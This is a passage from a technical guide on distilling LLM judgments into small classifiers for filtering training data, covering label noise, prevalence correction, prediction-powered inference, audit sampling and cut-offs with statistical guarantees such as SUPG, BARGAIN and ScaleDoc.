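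Zhao and colleagues then split the data in half, trained a student on each half, and had each student relabel the half it had not trained on. After three rounds, F1 on biomedical text was 67.5, compared with 63.8 for ordinary distillation and 60.0 for the teacher. A team building a filter could use the same split to look for doubtful verdicts. If a student disagrees with a verdict it never trained on, that document is a good candidate for a gold label.

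HarmAug's student and the chess student are weaker evidence for averaging. HarmAug's student was also trained on the dataset's own labels, and the chess student was hardly more accurate than its teacher.

### Errors that the student learns

The teacher's errors average out only if nothing in the text predicts them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model may give the same answer to the same text every time, but argue that its errors are still random across texts, which is the weakest step in their argument. If the teacher flags every news report that quotes dangerous advice, journalistic style predicts the error, and the student will learn to flag such reports too.

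More verdicts from the same teacher only reinforce its bias in the student. Hu and colleagues construct a case, for models that generate text, in which a student trained to match a biased teacher keeps an error even with unlimited data, although the teacher is better than any student could be. Their remedy is to first correct the teacher with trusted feedback on other questions, which works if the correction carries over to the new ones.

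A test that uses the same teacher's verdicts can't reveal errors of this kind. In the table above, it would count as successes the 60 acceptable documents that both models flag.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, measured how far shared errors can distort a test. They built a "perfect" ranking of search results from people's relevance ratings, then compared it with language models' rankings using NDCG, a standard score that is higher when the relevant results are nearer the top. On the 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 by the human ratings, and the best language model scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the results instead, every language model's ranking beat the perfect one, which scored 0.864 while that same model scored 0.947.

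Some of that reversal may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which the "perfect" ranking repeats because it is built from them. But only one of the seven rankings came from a Gemini model. So labeling a test with a second language model doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors are independent.

### AUROC measured on wrong labels

If the errors in the test labels really are random, their effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Let *α* be the share of the teacher's "yes" verdicts that are wrong and *β* the share of its "no" verdicts that are wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

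measured AUROC = (1 − *α* − *β*) × true AUROC + (*α* + *β*)/2.

With *α* = 10%, *β* = 5% and a true AUROC of 0.95, the measured AUROC is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.075 = 0.88. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows where the drop comes from by splitting the comparison between a document drawn from the "yes" verdicts and one drawn from the "no" verdicts into four kinds of pair.

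| "Yes" document | "No" document | Share of pairs | Chance that the "yes" document scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be removed | Acceptable | 85.5% | 0.95 |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| Should be removed | Should be removed | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| Acceptable | Should be removed | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.88. Even a perfect student would measure only 0.925.

The formula uses the shares of the teacher's verdicts that are wrong. When positives are rare, the share of wrong "yes" verdicts can be large even if the teacher seems accurate. The teacher in the calibration example flagged 90% of positives and 3% of acceptable documents. At 1% prevalence, 77% of its "yes" verdicts are wrong, and a student with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.60 against those verdicts.

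Random errors in the verdicts don't change how students rank by AUROC, because a higher true AUROC always gives a higher measured one. A team could therefore use noisy verdicts to choose between two students. Menon and colleagues present evidence that AUROC and balanced error (the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate) are essentially the only measures that preserve rankings in this way.

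All of this assumes that, within each class, the teacher's errors do not depend on the document. For example, the acceptable documents that the teacher wrongly flags must have scores typical of acceptable documents. Copied errors violate this assumption and make the measured AUROC too high instead of too low. Suppose the teacher says "yes" to 200 documents, 20 of them wrongly, and "no" to 800, 40 of them wrongly, which gives the same error shares as before, 10% and 5%. A student that copies every verdict, scoring 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", has a measured AUROC of 1.00. Against the true labels, it catches 180 of 220 positives and flags 20 of 780 acceptable documents, for an AUROC of 0.90.

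So the same shares of wrong labels can make a true AUROC of 0.95 look like 0.88, or a true AUROC of 0.90 look like 1.00. In practice, a student probably copies some of the teacher's errors and makes some of its own, and we can't tell the mixture from the measured AUROC alone. But we can check whether the measured AUROC is higher than random errors would allow. If *α* is 10% and *β* is 5% when measured against gold labels, the maximum with random errors is 0.925, so a student that scores clearly higher must share some of the teacher's errors.

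### Training on human labels instead

*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, October 2025) tests small classifiers trained on people's judgments instead of a language model's. Each classifier decides whether a passage is relevant to one search topic. It started from an existing ranking model and was trained on 64 to 256 judgments. The classifiers' agreement with human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was between 0.81 and 0.88. For five prompted language models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-Next, alpha was between 0.32 and 0.58.

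The language models called many more passages relevant than the assessors did. Showing the models eight judged examples did not consistently improve their results. It raised Qwen3-Next's alpha from 0.55 to 0.58 with one prompt but lowered the alpha of a smaller model, Ministral-3, from 0.49 to 0.32.

The same study also contains the strongest evidence for using a language model's labels. When Gienapp and colleagues used them to rank competing search systems, the order correlated fairly well with the order from human labels (0.79 to 0.87, using NDCG over the top 50 results). A lenient judge raises every system's score, so much of the error cancels when systems are compared. The errors did not cancel in Balog and colleagues' experiment because only some systems shared the judge's errors. A filter decides on each document separately, so its errors do not cancel either.

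The comparison gave the classifiers an advantage, because they learned one assessor's idea of relevance from far more examples than the language models received. The language models were also less capable than those of late 2026. The study did not include a classifier trained on a language model's judgments, so it doesn't show whether distillation would have done worse.

Still, a team that can get a few hundred gold labels should try training on them directly, provided they include enough positives. In the tests with small training sets, about one in eight training passages was relevant. In the running example, a random sample of the 50,000 documents would have a higher share of relevant documents than that, but one from the whole collection would have a far lower share.

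### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Gold labels can also correct a total based on a much larger number of verdicts or flags. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of a collection and, when checked against gold labels, catches 90% of the documents that should be removed (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and passes 98% of the acceptable ones (its *specificity*).

If no document needed removal, it would still flag 2%. Each percentage point of documents that should be removed adds 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 points to the flagged share. The true rate is therefore

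(5% − 2%) / 0.88 = 3.4%.

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which converted a flagged share of 3.87% into a prevalence of 1% in the calibration example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

The answer is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. With *v* for the flagged share among *n* documents, *p* for the corrected rate, *R* for recall, *F* for the false positive rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of gold-labeled positives and acceptable documents, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance as approximately

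[*v*(1 − *v*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* − *F*)².

When *p* is small, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most gold labels should go to acceptable documents. With 400 gold labels split equally and a very large *n*, the 95% interval is 3.4% plus or minus about 2.1 points. The paper's rule for dividing the labels gives about 8.5 acceptable documents for each positive, which reduces the margin to 1.6 points.

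But gold-labeling 400 random documents and ignoring the classifier would give a margin of 1.8 points, so the correction gains very little here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found a similar result for seven language models that judged which of two chatbot answers people prefer. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

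When a classifier flags only a small share of items, all of those flags may be false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. The judge was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. Whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula that corrects for its errors gave a negative rate, which the study replaced with zero. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so even if the judge flagged 5% of pairs, all of them could be false alarms.

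The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the gold set as in the collection. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when they differ. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of the judge's quality, so the error that a mismatch causes in the estimate grows in proportion to 1 divided by that value. On biology questions, the value for one judge was 0.18 when it marked one model's answers and 0.53 when it marked another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models led to a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

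A filter team makes the same mistake if it measures error rates on random documents and applies them after the first stage. Suppose the student's false positive rate is 5% on random documents but 20% on the 50,000, with a recall of 90% on both. The student then flags 33.3% of the 50,000. Correcting that figure with the 5% rate gives a prevalence of 33%, while correcting it with the 20% rate gives the true prevalence of 19%.

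### Prediction-powered inference

A method that makes no assumption about how the student's errors are distributed is *prediction-powered inference*, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It starts from the student's average prediction over the whole collection, then adds the average error found in a random gold-labeled sample. *PERRY* (2025) writes it as

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)),

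where *f* is the student's prediction, *y* is the truth, the first sum covers all *N* documents, and the second covers the *n* with gold labels.

Suppose the student flags 5% of the collection. In a random sample of 400 documents, it flags 24, of which 15 should be removed and 9 are acceptable, and it misses 2. The gold labels alone put the true rate at 17/400 = 4.25%. But the sample happened to contain too many flagged documents, 6% instead of 5%. The method avoids this accident by using the sample only to count mistakes. The 2 misses add to the rate and the 9 false alarms subtract from it:

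5% + (2 − 9)/400 = 3.25%.

The margin is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the gold labels alone.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states the two conditions: the gold-labeled documents must come from the same distribution as the rest, and the student must not have trained on either set. The student doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one can make the interval wider than it would be with the gold labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, removes this drawback with a weight *λ* on the predictions. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, write the weighted estimate as *λ* times the average prediction, plus the average of *y* − *λf* in the gold sample. With a weight of 0, the student's predictions have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 3.6% and a margin of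 1.4 points.

Divekar and Majumder applied the method to an Amazon shopping service in India that had no dedicated annotators, to estimate what share of the top four search results was relevant. On public data with 30 gold-labeled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's relevance judgments for 300 more queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.45 percentage points. Adding judgments for 60,000 queries gave no improvement over the gold labels alone. On the Amazon service, with 100 gold-labeled queries, they used the method to pick the best of three versions of the search, and a later test with real users confirmed the choice.

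*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference is biased if the gold set has a different prevalence from the collection, while the Rogan-Gladen correction remains correct as long as the error rates are unchanged. Rogan-Gladen may therefore suit a gold set that is old or enriched with positives. For a filter, changes in the error rates are usually the bigger worry, because those rates depend on which documents reach it. It is therefore safer to use prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample of those documents.

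### Auditing the running example

A team has to sample from three piles to measure the whole pipeline. Suppose again that the filter has 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate on the 50,000 documents it receives, and people read 300 random documents from each pile.

| Pile | Documents | Errors in the pile | Errors expected among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 16,650 | 8,100 false alarms | 146 |
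| Passed by the filter | 33,350 | 950 misses | 8.5 |
| Never handed on | 950,000 | 500 misses | 0.16 |

The sample of flagged documents gives a good estimate of precision. People would find eight or nine misses among the 300 documents the filter passed, enough to show a problem and its rough size.

The 300 audited documents that never reached the filter would contain 0.16 misses on average, so about 85% of such audits would find none there. Yet the full set of documents that never reached the filter holds more than a third of the unwanted material left in the collection. People would have to read about 16,000 documents from that set to find eight or nine misses.

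The teacher could do most of that reading. At GPT-4o's price for film reviews, reading 16,000 short texts would cost about $13. A teacher with 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate would flag nearly 500 of them for people to check. The audit would still miss whatever the teacher misses, so people should also read a random sample of the texts the teacher does not flag.

An audit done entirely by the teacher would misidentify the student's misses. In the table of 1,000 documents at the start of this section, the student passes 756, of which 25 should be removed. The teacher would flag 32 of the 756 as misses, but 21 of those are acceptable, and it would fail to flag 14 of the 25 real misses.

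### Sampling by score band

A team can learn more from the same 300 gold labels by using the student's scores to choose which documents to label. Most misses probably score just below the cut-off, while most of the passed documents score near zero. For example, people could read 100 random documents from each of three score bands among the 33,350 that the filter passed.

| Score | Documents | True misses | Misses found in 100 | Estimated misses |
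|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 25,000 | 100 | 1 | 250 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 6,000 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| 0.3 to the cut-off | 2,350 | 550 | 23 | 541 |

The estimate for each band is the share of misses found times the number of documents in the band. These estimates add up to 1,091 misses, while the true number is 950. Weighting by band size is essential because pooling the results would give 29 misses in 300, or 9.7%, which would mean more than 3,200 misses in the pile.

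An audit of this kind would have a margin of error of about 450 misses either way, compared with 630 for 300 documents drawn at random from the whole pile. A random sample would need about 600 documents to do as well. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where each miss in the sample represents 250 documents.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) combines bands with prediction-powered inference and shows that this can give much tighter intervals when the automatic judge is more accurate in some bands than in others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates separately in each band and restricts them to a range that is plausible given the gold labels. This restriction adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The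 method's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when gold labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues divide documents into bands of equal size, then either allocate gold labels in proportion to band size or give extra labels to bands where the answers are more uncertain. Equal bands suit a filter less well. If the 33,350 passed documents were divided into three equal bands, two would fall entirely below a score of 0.1, leaving one band for all the documents near the cut-off.

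The student can also score the 950,000 documents that never reached it. Its scores may be less reliable there, because it trained on a different kind of document, but the weighted estimate stays unbiased as long as people sample at random within each band. If the 10,000 highest-scoring documents contained 300 of the 500 misses, reading a random 200 of those documents would find about six misses. The other 200 misses would be spread over 940,000 documents, or one in 4,700, and an audit of this size would almost certainly find none of them.

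## How is the cut-off chosen, and can its errors be bounded?

Many classifiers have a default cut-off of 0.5, but filters often use a very different one, such as the 0.0105 used in *Deep Ignorance*. The best choice depends on what the team wants to protect. The 1,000 gold-labeled documents from the reliability table, 190 of which should be removed, give these results at four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
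|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 75% | 47% | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 170 | 71% | 63% | 6.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 63% | 73% | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 52% | 82% | 17.9% | 0.63 |

A team that wants the highest F1 would choose a cut-off of 0.4. One that tolerates a false positive rate of 7% would choose 0.6, and one that can accept losing 12% of its documents would choose 0.8.

Removing a fixed share of each batch makes the amount of data lost predictable. If the student sends that share to the large model instead, the number of calls is predictable. But the rule ignores how much unwanted material each batch contains. If the filter is set to remove 12% and only 2% of the next batch should be removed, at least five-sixths of what it removes will be acceptable.

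Fixing the false positive rate limits the share of acceptable documents lost, and a team can choose the cut-off using acceptable documents alone. Precision still varies with the prevalence of unacceptable documents.

If the cut-off is chosen to maximize F1, a worse student removes doubtful documents more readily, which few teams would want. F1 equals 2 × TP / (flagged + positives), where TP is the number of flagged documents that should be removed and "positives" is the number of all documents that should be removed. Flagging another *n* documents, of which a share *q* are positive, adds 2*qn* to the numerator and *n* to the denominator, so F1 rises only if *q* is more than half the current F1. With a best F1 of 0.68, the rule flags groups that are more than 34% positive. With a weak student whose best F1 is 0.2, it flags groups that are more than 10% positive.

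### A cut-off from the costs of the two errors

Suppose a false flag costs *a* and a miss costs *b*. If a document has probability *p* of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average and passing it costs *pb*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The cut-off is 0.5 if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad. The 10% threshold that doctors often use with ADNEX therefore implies that missing a malignant tumor is nine times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign one.

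The rule needs calibrated scores because *p* is a probability. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 0.8. The student in the example gives 120 documents an average score of 0.95 and flags them all, but only 90 of them should be removed. The 30 false flags do as much harm as 120 misses, whereas passing all 120 documents would have caused only 90 misses, so this filter is worse than no filter. After recalibration, those documents would score about 0.75 and the rule would correctly pass them.

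A team with enough gold labels can skip recalibration by adding up the harm from errors at each cut-off and choosing the cut-off with the lowest total. This uses only error counts, so the scores can be on any scale.

Escalation adds another option. If a call to a judge that is always right costs *e*, escalating is the cheapest choice when

*e*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *e*/*a*.

If each error adds a loss of 1 and each call to the large model adds a loss of 0.1, the filter should have two cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.9. The student should classify documents that score below 0.1 or above 0.9 and send the rest to the large model.

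Many teams can't quantify the harm of a miss but can state a target, such as at least 90% recall. They then need to know whether a cut-off that meets the target on a sample will also meet it on the rest of the collection.

### What 300 items without an error prove

Suppose people read 300 random documents that the filter passed and find none that should have been removed. If 1% of the passed documents were misses, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

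1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

So finding no errors in 300 items puts an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. In the running example, the filter passes 33,350 documents, so there could still be up to about 330 misses.

The *Clopper-Pearson limit* extends this to samples that contain errors. For *k* errors among *n* items, it is the error rate at which the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer is 5%.

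| Errors in 300 items | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The limit requires a random sample but holds for any student, even one that is badly calibrated or hardly better than chance. It bounds precision when applied to flagged documents, where the errors are false alarms, and recall when applied to positives, where the errors are misses.

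Bounding recall requires a large sample when positives are rare. To show that recall is at least 90%, a team needs a sample with at least 29 positives, and the filter must catch all of them. Among the 50,000 documents the first stage passes on, a random sample of about 150 would contain 29 positives. At a prevalence of 1%, the sample would need about 2,900 documents.

### Trying many cut-offs on one sample

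The limit holds for one cut-off chosen before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose a team tests 20 cut-offs that all miss the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that picks the most convenient cut-off that passed is therefore quite likely to end up with one that misses the target.

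Cut-offs tested on the same sample share most of their documents, so the real risk is usually lower than 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* is a simple fix that divides the allowed failure probability among the tests, and it works however the tests are related. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and a clean sample of 300 gives an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%.

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, measured how often a cut-off chosen from a sample, without any correction, misses its target on the full data. In each trial, they drew a sample and chose the best cut-off that reached 90% precision or recall on it. On some datasets, the cut-offs missed the precision target in up to 75% of trials and the recall target in up to 50%. The worst results were around 20%.

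The difference between precision and recall is expected, because recall can only fall as the cut-off rises, while precision can rise or fall. Recall measured on the sample therefore crosses 90% at one point, which is on the wrong side of the true crossing about half the time. With precision, the search has more chances to find a cut-off that meets the target on the sample only by luck.

Choosing a cut-off on a validation set is common. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) calls this a heuristic that guarantees neither recall nor precision, although systems that use it have answered queries 10 to 3,000 times faster than they would by running the large model on every item.

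### SUPG and BARGAIN

Much of the work on guarantees comes from database research. A user asks a yes-or-no question about every item in a collection, a cheap model scores all the items, and an expensive judge labels only some of them. Database papers call the cheap model a *proxy* and the judge an *oracle*. They correspond to the student and the teacher, although the oracle is sometimes a person and the proxy is sometimes a smaller language model not trained on the oracle's labels. A positive is usually an item the user wants to find, but the statistics are the same when it is an item to remove.

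Kang and colleagues worked with biologists who had nine months of video of flowers and wanted to find the frames with hummingbirds, which made up fewer than one in a thousand. The biologists asked for at least 90% recall, with at most a 5% chance of missing that target. The resulting method, SUPG, lets the user set a target for precision or recall, a failure probability and a limit on the number of labels.

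SUPG labels more of the high-scoring items, because a random sample would contain almost no positives. It draws most of the sample with probability proportional to the square root of each item's score, and the rest uniformly at random in case the scores are misleading. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

For a precision target, SUPG uses half of the labels to estimate an upper limit on the number of positives. If there are at most 1,000, no cut-off that returns more than 1,111 items can have 90% precision, so SUPG uses the remaining labels on the top 1,111. It then tests a series of cut-offs among these items, dividing the allowed failure probability between them. In one test, the labels cost $80, while having people label all 50,000 images would have cost $4,000.

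SUPG's margins rely on the normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. If 100 labeled items contain no errors, the estimated spread is zero, so the margin is zero too, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate would be 3%. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) reports cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the allowed failure probability was 10%.

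Their own method, BARGAIN, has guarantees that hold for small samples, and it doesn't divide the failure probability among the cut-offs. For a precision target, it starts at the strictest cut-off and works down. At each one, it labels random items above the cut-off until a statistical test confirms that precision is high enough, then moves to the next. When the labels run out, it returns the last cut-off that passed. BARGAIN can return a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches. The chance of that is at most the failure probability of a single test, however many cut-offs there are.

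The drawback is that BARGAIN never reaches a good cut-off that lies below a bad one. But when Zeighami and colleagues plotted precision for six real datasets, they found that it rarely dropped below a target and then recovered as the cut-off fell.

The choice of test also affects what precision can be confirmed with a given number of labels. A simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the labels vary, adds a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the failure probability and *n* is the number of labels above the cut-off. With 50 labels and δ = 10%, the margin is 15 percentage points, so this method cannot confirm 90% precision even if all 50 items are positive. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate in that case is 4.5%, which is low enough to confirm it. BARGAIN's test also gives a tighter bound when the labels vary little, and it remains valid when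 someone checks the result after every new label.

Across eight datasets, BARGAIN avoided up to 86% more calls to the expensive model than SUPG when the target was accuracy. With a precision target, its recall was up to 118% higher.

Recall targets are harder to guarantee. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a dataset has few positives, no method can guarantee a recall target on every possible dataset and still return a usefully precise set. A few positives could be hidden among a huge number of low-scoring items, and ruling that out would mean labeling most of those items. BARGAIN therefore lets the user choose a weaker guarantee that assumes score ranges with very few positives can be ignored. A filter that has to catch rare material may need to find the positives in those ranges.

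### ScaleDoc

*ScaleDoc* (Zhang, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trains a new small network for each question. A language model first turns every document into a vector, which the system stores and reuses. When a question arrives, GPT-4o labels a small sample of documents, and the network learns from those labels to score the vectors. ScaleDoc answers "no" for documents that score below a lower cut-off and "yes" for those above an upper one, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

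ScaleDoc sets the two cut-offs using GPT-4o's labels on another 5% of the documents, spread across the range of scores. It divides the scores into 64 bins and estimates the distribution of positives and negatives. It adds a little random data to empty bins, so that they aren't treated as free of errors, and smooths the result with a moving average. It then searches for the pair of cut-offs that meets the target on these estimates with the fewest calls to GPT-4o. On average, about 28% of the documents still went to GPT-4o.

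ScaleDoc also proves that the cut-offs will meet the target with high probability if the estimate exceeds the target by a certain margin. But the search doesn't apply that margin, because the paper argues that the coarseness of the bins makes up for it. The proof also covers only a single pair of cut-offs, while the search picks the best of many. The margin is large: with 500 labels, a fifth of them positive, a target of 90% and a failure probability of 5%, it would use up three-quarters of the allowed error even if the student had made no mistakes in the sample. The evidence that ScaleDoc is reliable therefore has to come from its test results.

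### Kim and colleagues' method, step by step

Kim and colleagues argue that earlier methods are too cautious because they add the same safety margin whether or not the sample is large enough to trust. Their system first tries to filter the documents without training a student, using an earlier method called CSV. It sorts the documents into four clusters of similar texts, and the large model labels at least 100 documents from each. If at least 90% of a cluster's sample gets the same verdict, the whole cluster gets that verdict. Otherwise, the system splits the cluster in two and repeats the process. If some clusters are still mixed when the large model has labeled about 7% of the collection, the system trains a student on those labels.

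The student gives each document a probability *p* of "yes", which the system converts to a confidence:

*s* = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|.

A document with a *p* of 0.95 and one with a *p* of 0.05 both have a confidence of 0.9, so a single cut-off on confidence works like two cut-offs on *p*. The student classifies the documents above the confidence cut-off, and the large model judges the rest.

The large model then labels another 5% of the documents to set this cut-off. For each of about 200 candidate cut-offs, the system does the following.

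1. It takes the newly labeled documents above the candidate and divides them by confidence into 20 ranges with equal numbers of documents.
2. In each range, it measures the error rate, which is how often the student disagrees with the large model, and calculates the Clopper-Pearson upper limit.
3. It combines the two as 0.94 × measured rate + 0.06 × upper limit.
4. It multiplies each result by the number of documents in the whole collection that fall in that range, and adds up the expected errors.

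Of the candidates whose expected errors stay within the target, it chooses the one that sends the fewest documents to the large model.

For example, with 10,000 documents and a 90% target, the student may make up to 1,000 errors. Suppose a candidate would let it decide 8,000 documents, and that in each range it gets 2 of 20 labeled documents wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, the upper limit is 28%, and the weighted average is 0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 28% = 11.1%. The predicted total is then 888 errors, which is under 1,000, so the candidate is acceptable. Using the upper limit alone would predict about 2,260 errors and rule it out.

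The combined figure isn't a statistical upper limit, because 94% of it is the measured rate. If all 400 labeled documents in the example formed a single range, the 95% upper limit would be 12.8%, or about 1,030 errors, which is slightly too many. The method is a well-tuned rule of thumb that doesn't correct for trying 200 candidates, and the 0.06 was chosen to be small.

The ranges at any one cut-off hold equal numbers of labeled documents, so labels can't be much scarcer in one range than in another, although Kim and colleagues say that the margin grows only where labels are scarce. The number of labels per range does change as the cut-off rises. With 25 labels and no errors, a 95% limit adds 0.7 percentage points, and with 5 labels it adds 2.7.

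The system was tested on three collections of about 10,000 documents each, with 20 questions per collection and a target of 90%. The large model was Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Medical abstracts | Government reports | Patents | Questions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 915 s | 1,251 s | 256 s | 58 of 60 |
| BARGAIN | 580 s | 639 s | 209 s | 57 of 60 |
| ScaleDoc | 537 s | 765 s | 217 s | 53 of 60 |
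| Kim and colleagues | 287 s | 396 s | 105 s | 57 of 60 |

The times are averages per question. The new system was 1.6 to 2.0 times faster than the best earlier method on each collection and met the target on 95% of the questions, missing it on three. BARGAIN also missed the target on three questions, but its misses totaled 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the new system.

On the 17 medical questions that needed a student, the researchers kept the student fixed and changed only how they chose the cut-off, to isolate the effect of calibration.

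| Choice of cut-off | Average time | Questions that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate alone | 295 s | 12 of 17 |
| Combined with the upper limit | 329 s | 16 of 17 |
| ScaleDoc's smoothing | 363 s | 17 of 17 |
| Best possible, with every label known | 297 s | 17 of 17 |

Using the measured rate alone was as fast as the ideal choice only because it let the student decide documents that should have gone to the large model. A team that can't accept a miss might reasonably prefer ScaleDoc's smoothing here, which took about 10% more time than using the combined figure.

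Accuracy in these tests still means agreement with the large model, so any document the large model judges directly is automatically counted as correct. If the large model is right on 90% of the documents and the final answers agree with it on 90%, the final answers could be right on as few as 80%.

When positives are rare, a student that always answers "no" can meet a 90% agreement target. ScaleDoc uses F1 instead, but still measures it against the large model's labels.

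### Guarantees from small samples

Gold labels from experts are scarce, so a team may have only a hundred or so to set its cut-off. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies how useful error guarantees are with so few labels. Seven open models attempted school mathematics problems, and several kinds of score predicted whether each solution was right. The system accepted solutions that scored above a cut-off. The guarantee, which had a failure probability of 10%, was that the share of wrong solutions among those accepted would stay below a target. For a filter, the accepted solutions correspond to flagged documents, and the wrong ones among them to false alarms.

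The standard method tests up to 20 cut-offs with the Clopper-Pearson limit and divides the failure probability among them. If no cut-off passes, the method gives no guarantee and accepts no items. It needs a minimum number of labeled items above the cut-off, even if none of them is an error.

| Highest error share allowed | Items needed, one cut-off | Items needed, 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
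| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |

Real samples contain errors, which raises the number of labeled items required. If the true error share is 5% and the target is 10%, the method needs about 195 labeled items above the cut-off. Balaji had 67 to 158 labeled problems per model in total.

As a result, the method usually gave no guarantee. Balaji set the target error rate at three-quarters of each model's ordinary error rate, because accepting every solution would meet a target equal to the ordinary rate. For 15 of 21 combinations of model and score, the method issued a guarantee in at most 10% of repeated samples. On average, it accepted 5% of the solutions. With a target error rate of 5%, it accepted fewer than 0.1%.

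A guarantee can also be less reliable than the stated failure probability suggests if the method rarely issues one. The 10% failure probability is calculated over all samples, including those that give no guarantee and so can't fail. If a method issues a guarantee in 5% of samples, every one of those guarantees could be false and the method would still fail only 5% of the time. In general, the chance that an issued guarantee is false can be as high as the failure probability divided by the chance of issuing one. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method issued a guarantee in 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those guarantees were false. In most of the false cases, the error rate was only slightly above the target, typically by 4% to 12% in relative terms.

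Balaji's improved method resembles BARGAIN's. It fixes the list of cut-offs using the training data, tests them in order from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide the failure probability among the tests. Because its set of labels is fixed and too few labeled items lie above the strictest cut-off for any test to pass, it starts at a cut-off with enough labeled items above it. BARGAIN avoids this problem by drawing new labels from above each cut-off. With Balaji's improved method, the average share of accepted solutions rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of samples that gave a guarantee rose from 10% to 28%.

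More labels help only if the scores rank solutions well. In a simulation with an ordinary error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, about 200 labels were usually enough for a guarantee when the score had an AUROC of 0.76, and about 500 were enough to cover half of the solutions. A score with an AUROC of 0.66 covered less than half even with 3,000 labels. Before paying for gold labels, a team can roughly estimate the AUROC from its training data and run a similar simulation to see whether a guarantee is likely.

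### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee mainly assumes that the labeled sample comes from the same distribution as the documents the filter will process. For a second-stage filter, the sample must come from the documents the first stage passes on. If the documents later change, the guarantee no longer holds. When Kang and colleagues chose a cut-off for 95% recall on ordinary photographs and used it on foggy ones, recall was 54%.

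The simple limits also assume that the labeled items are independent. If 300 documents come from 30 templates and the student gets each template entirely right or entirely wrong, the sample gives only about as much information as 30 independent documents. If the sample contains no errors, the upper limit is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

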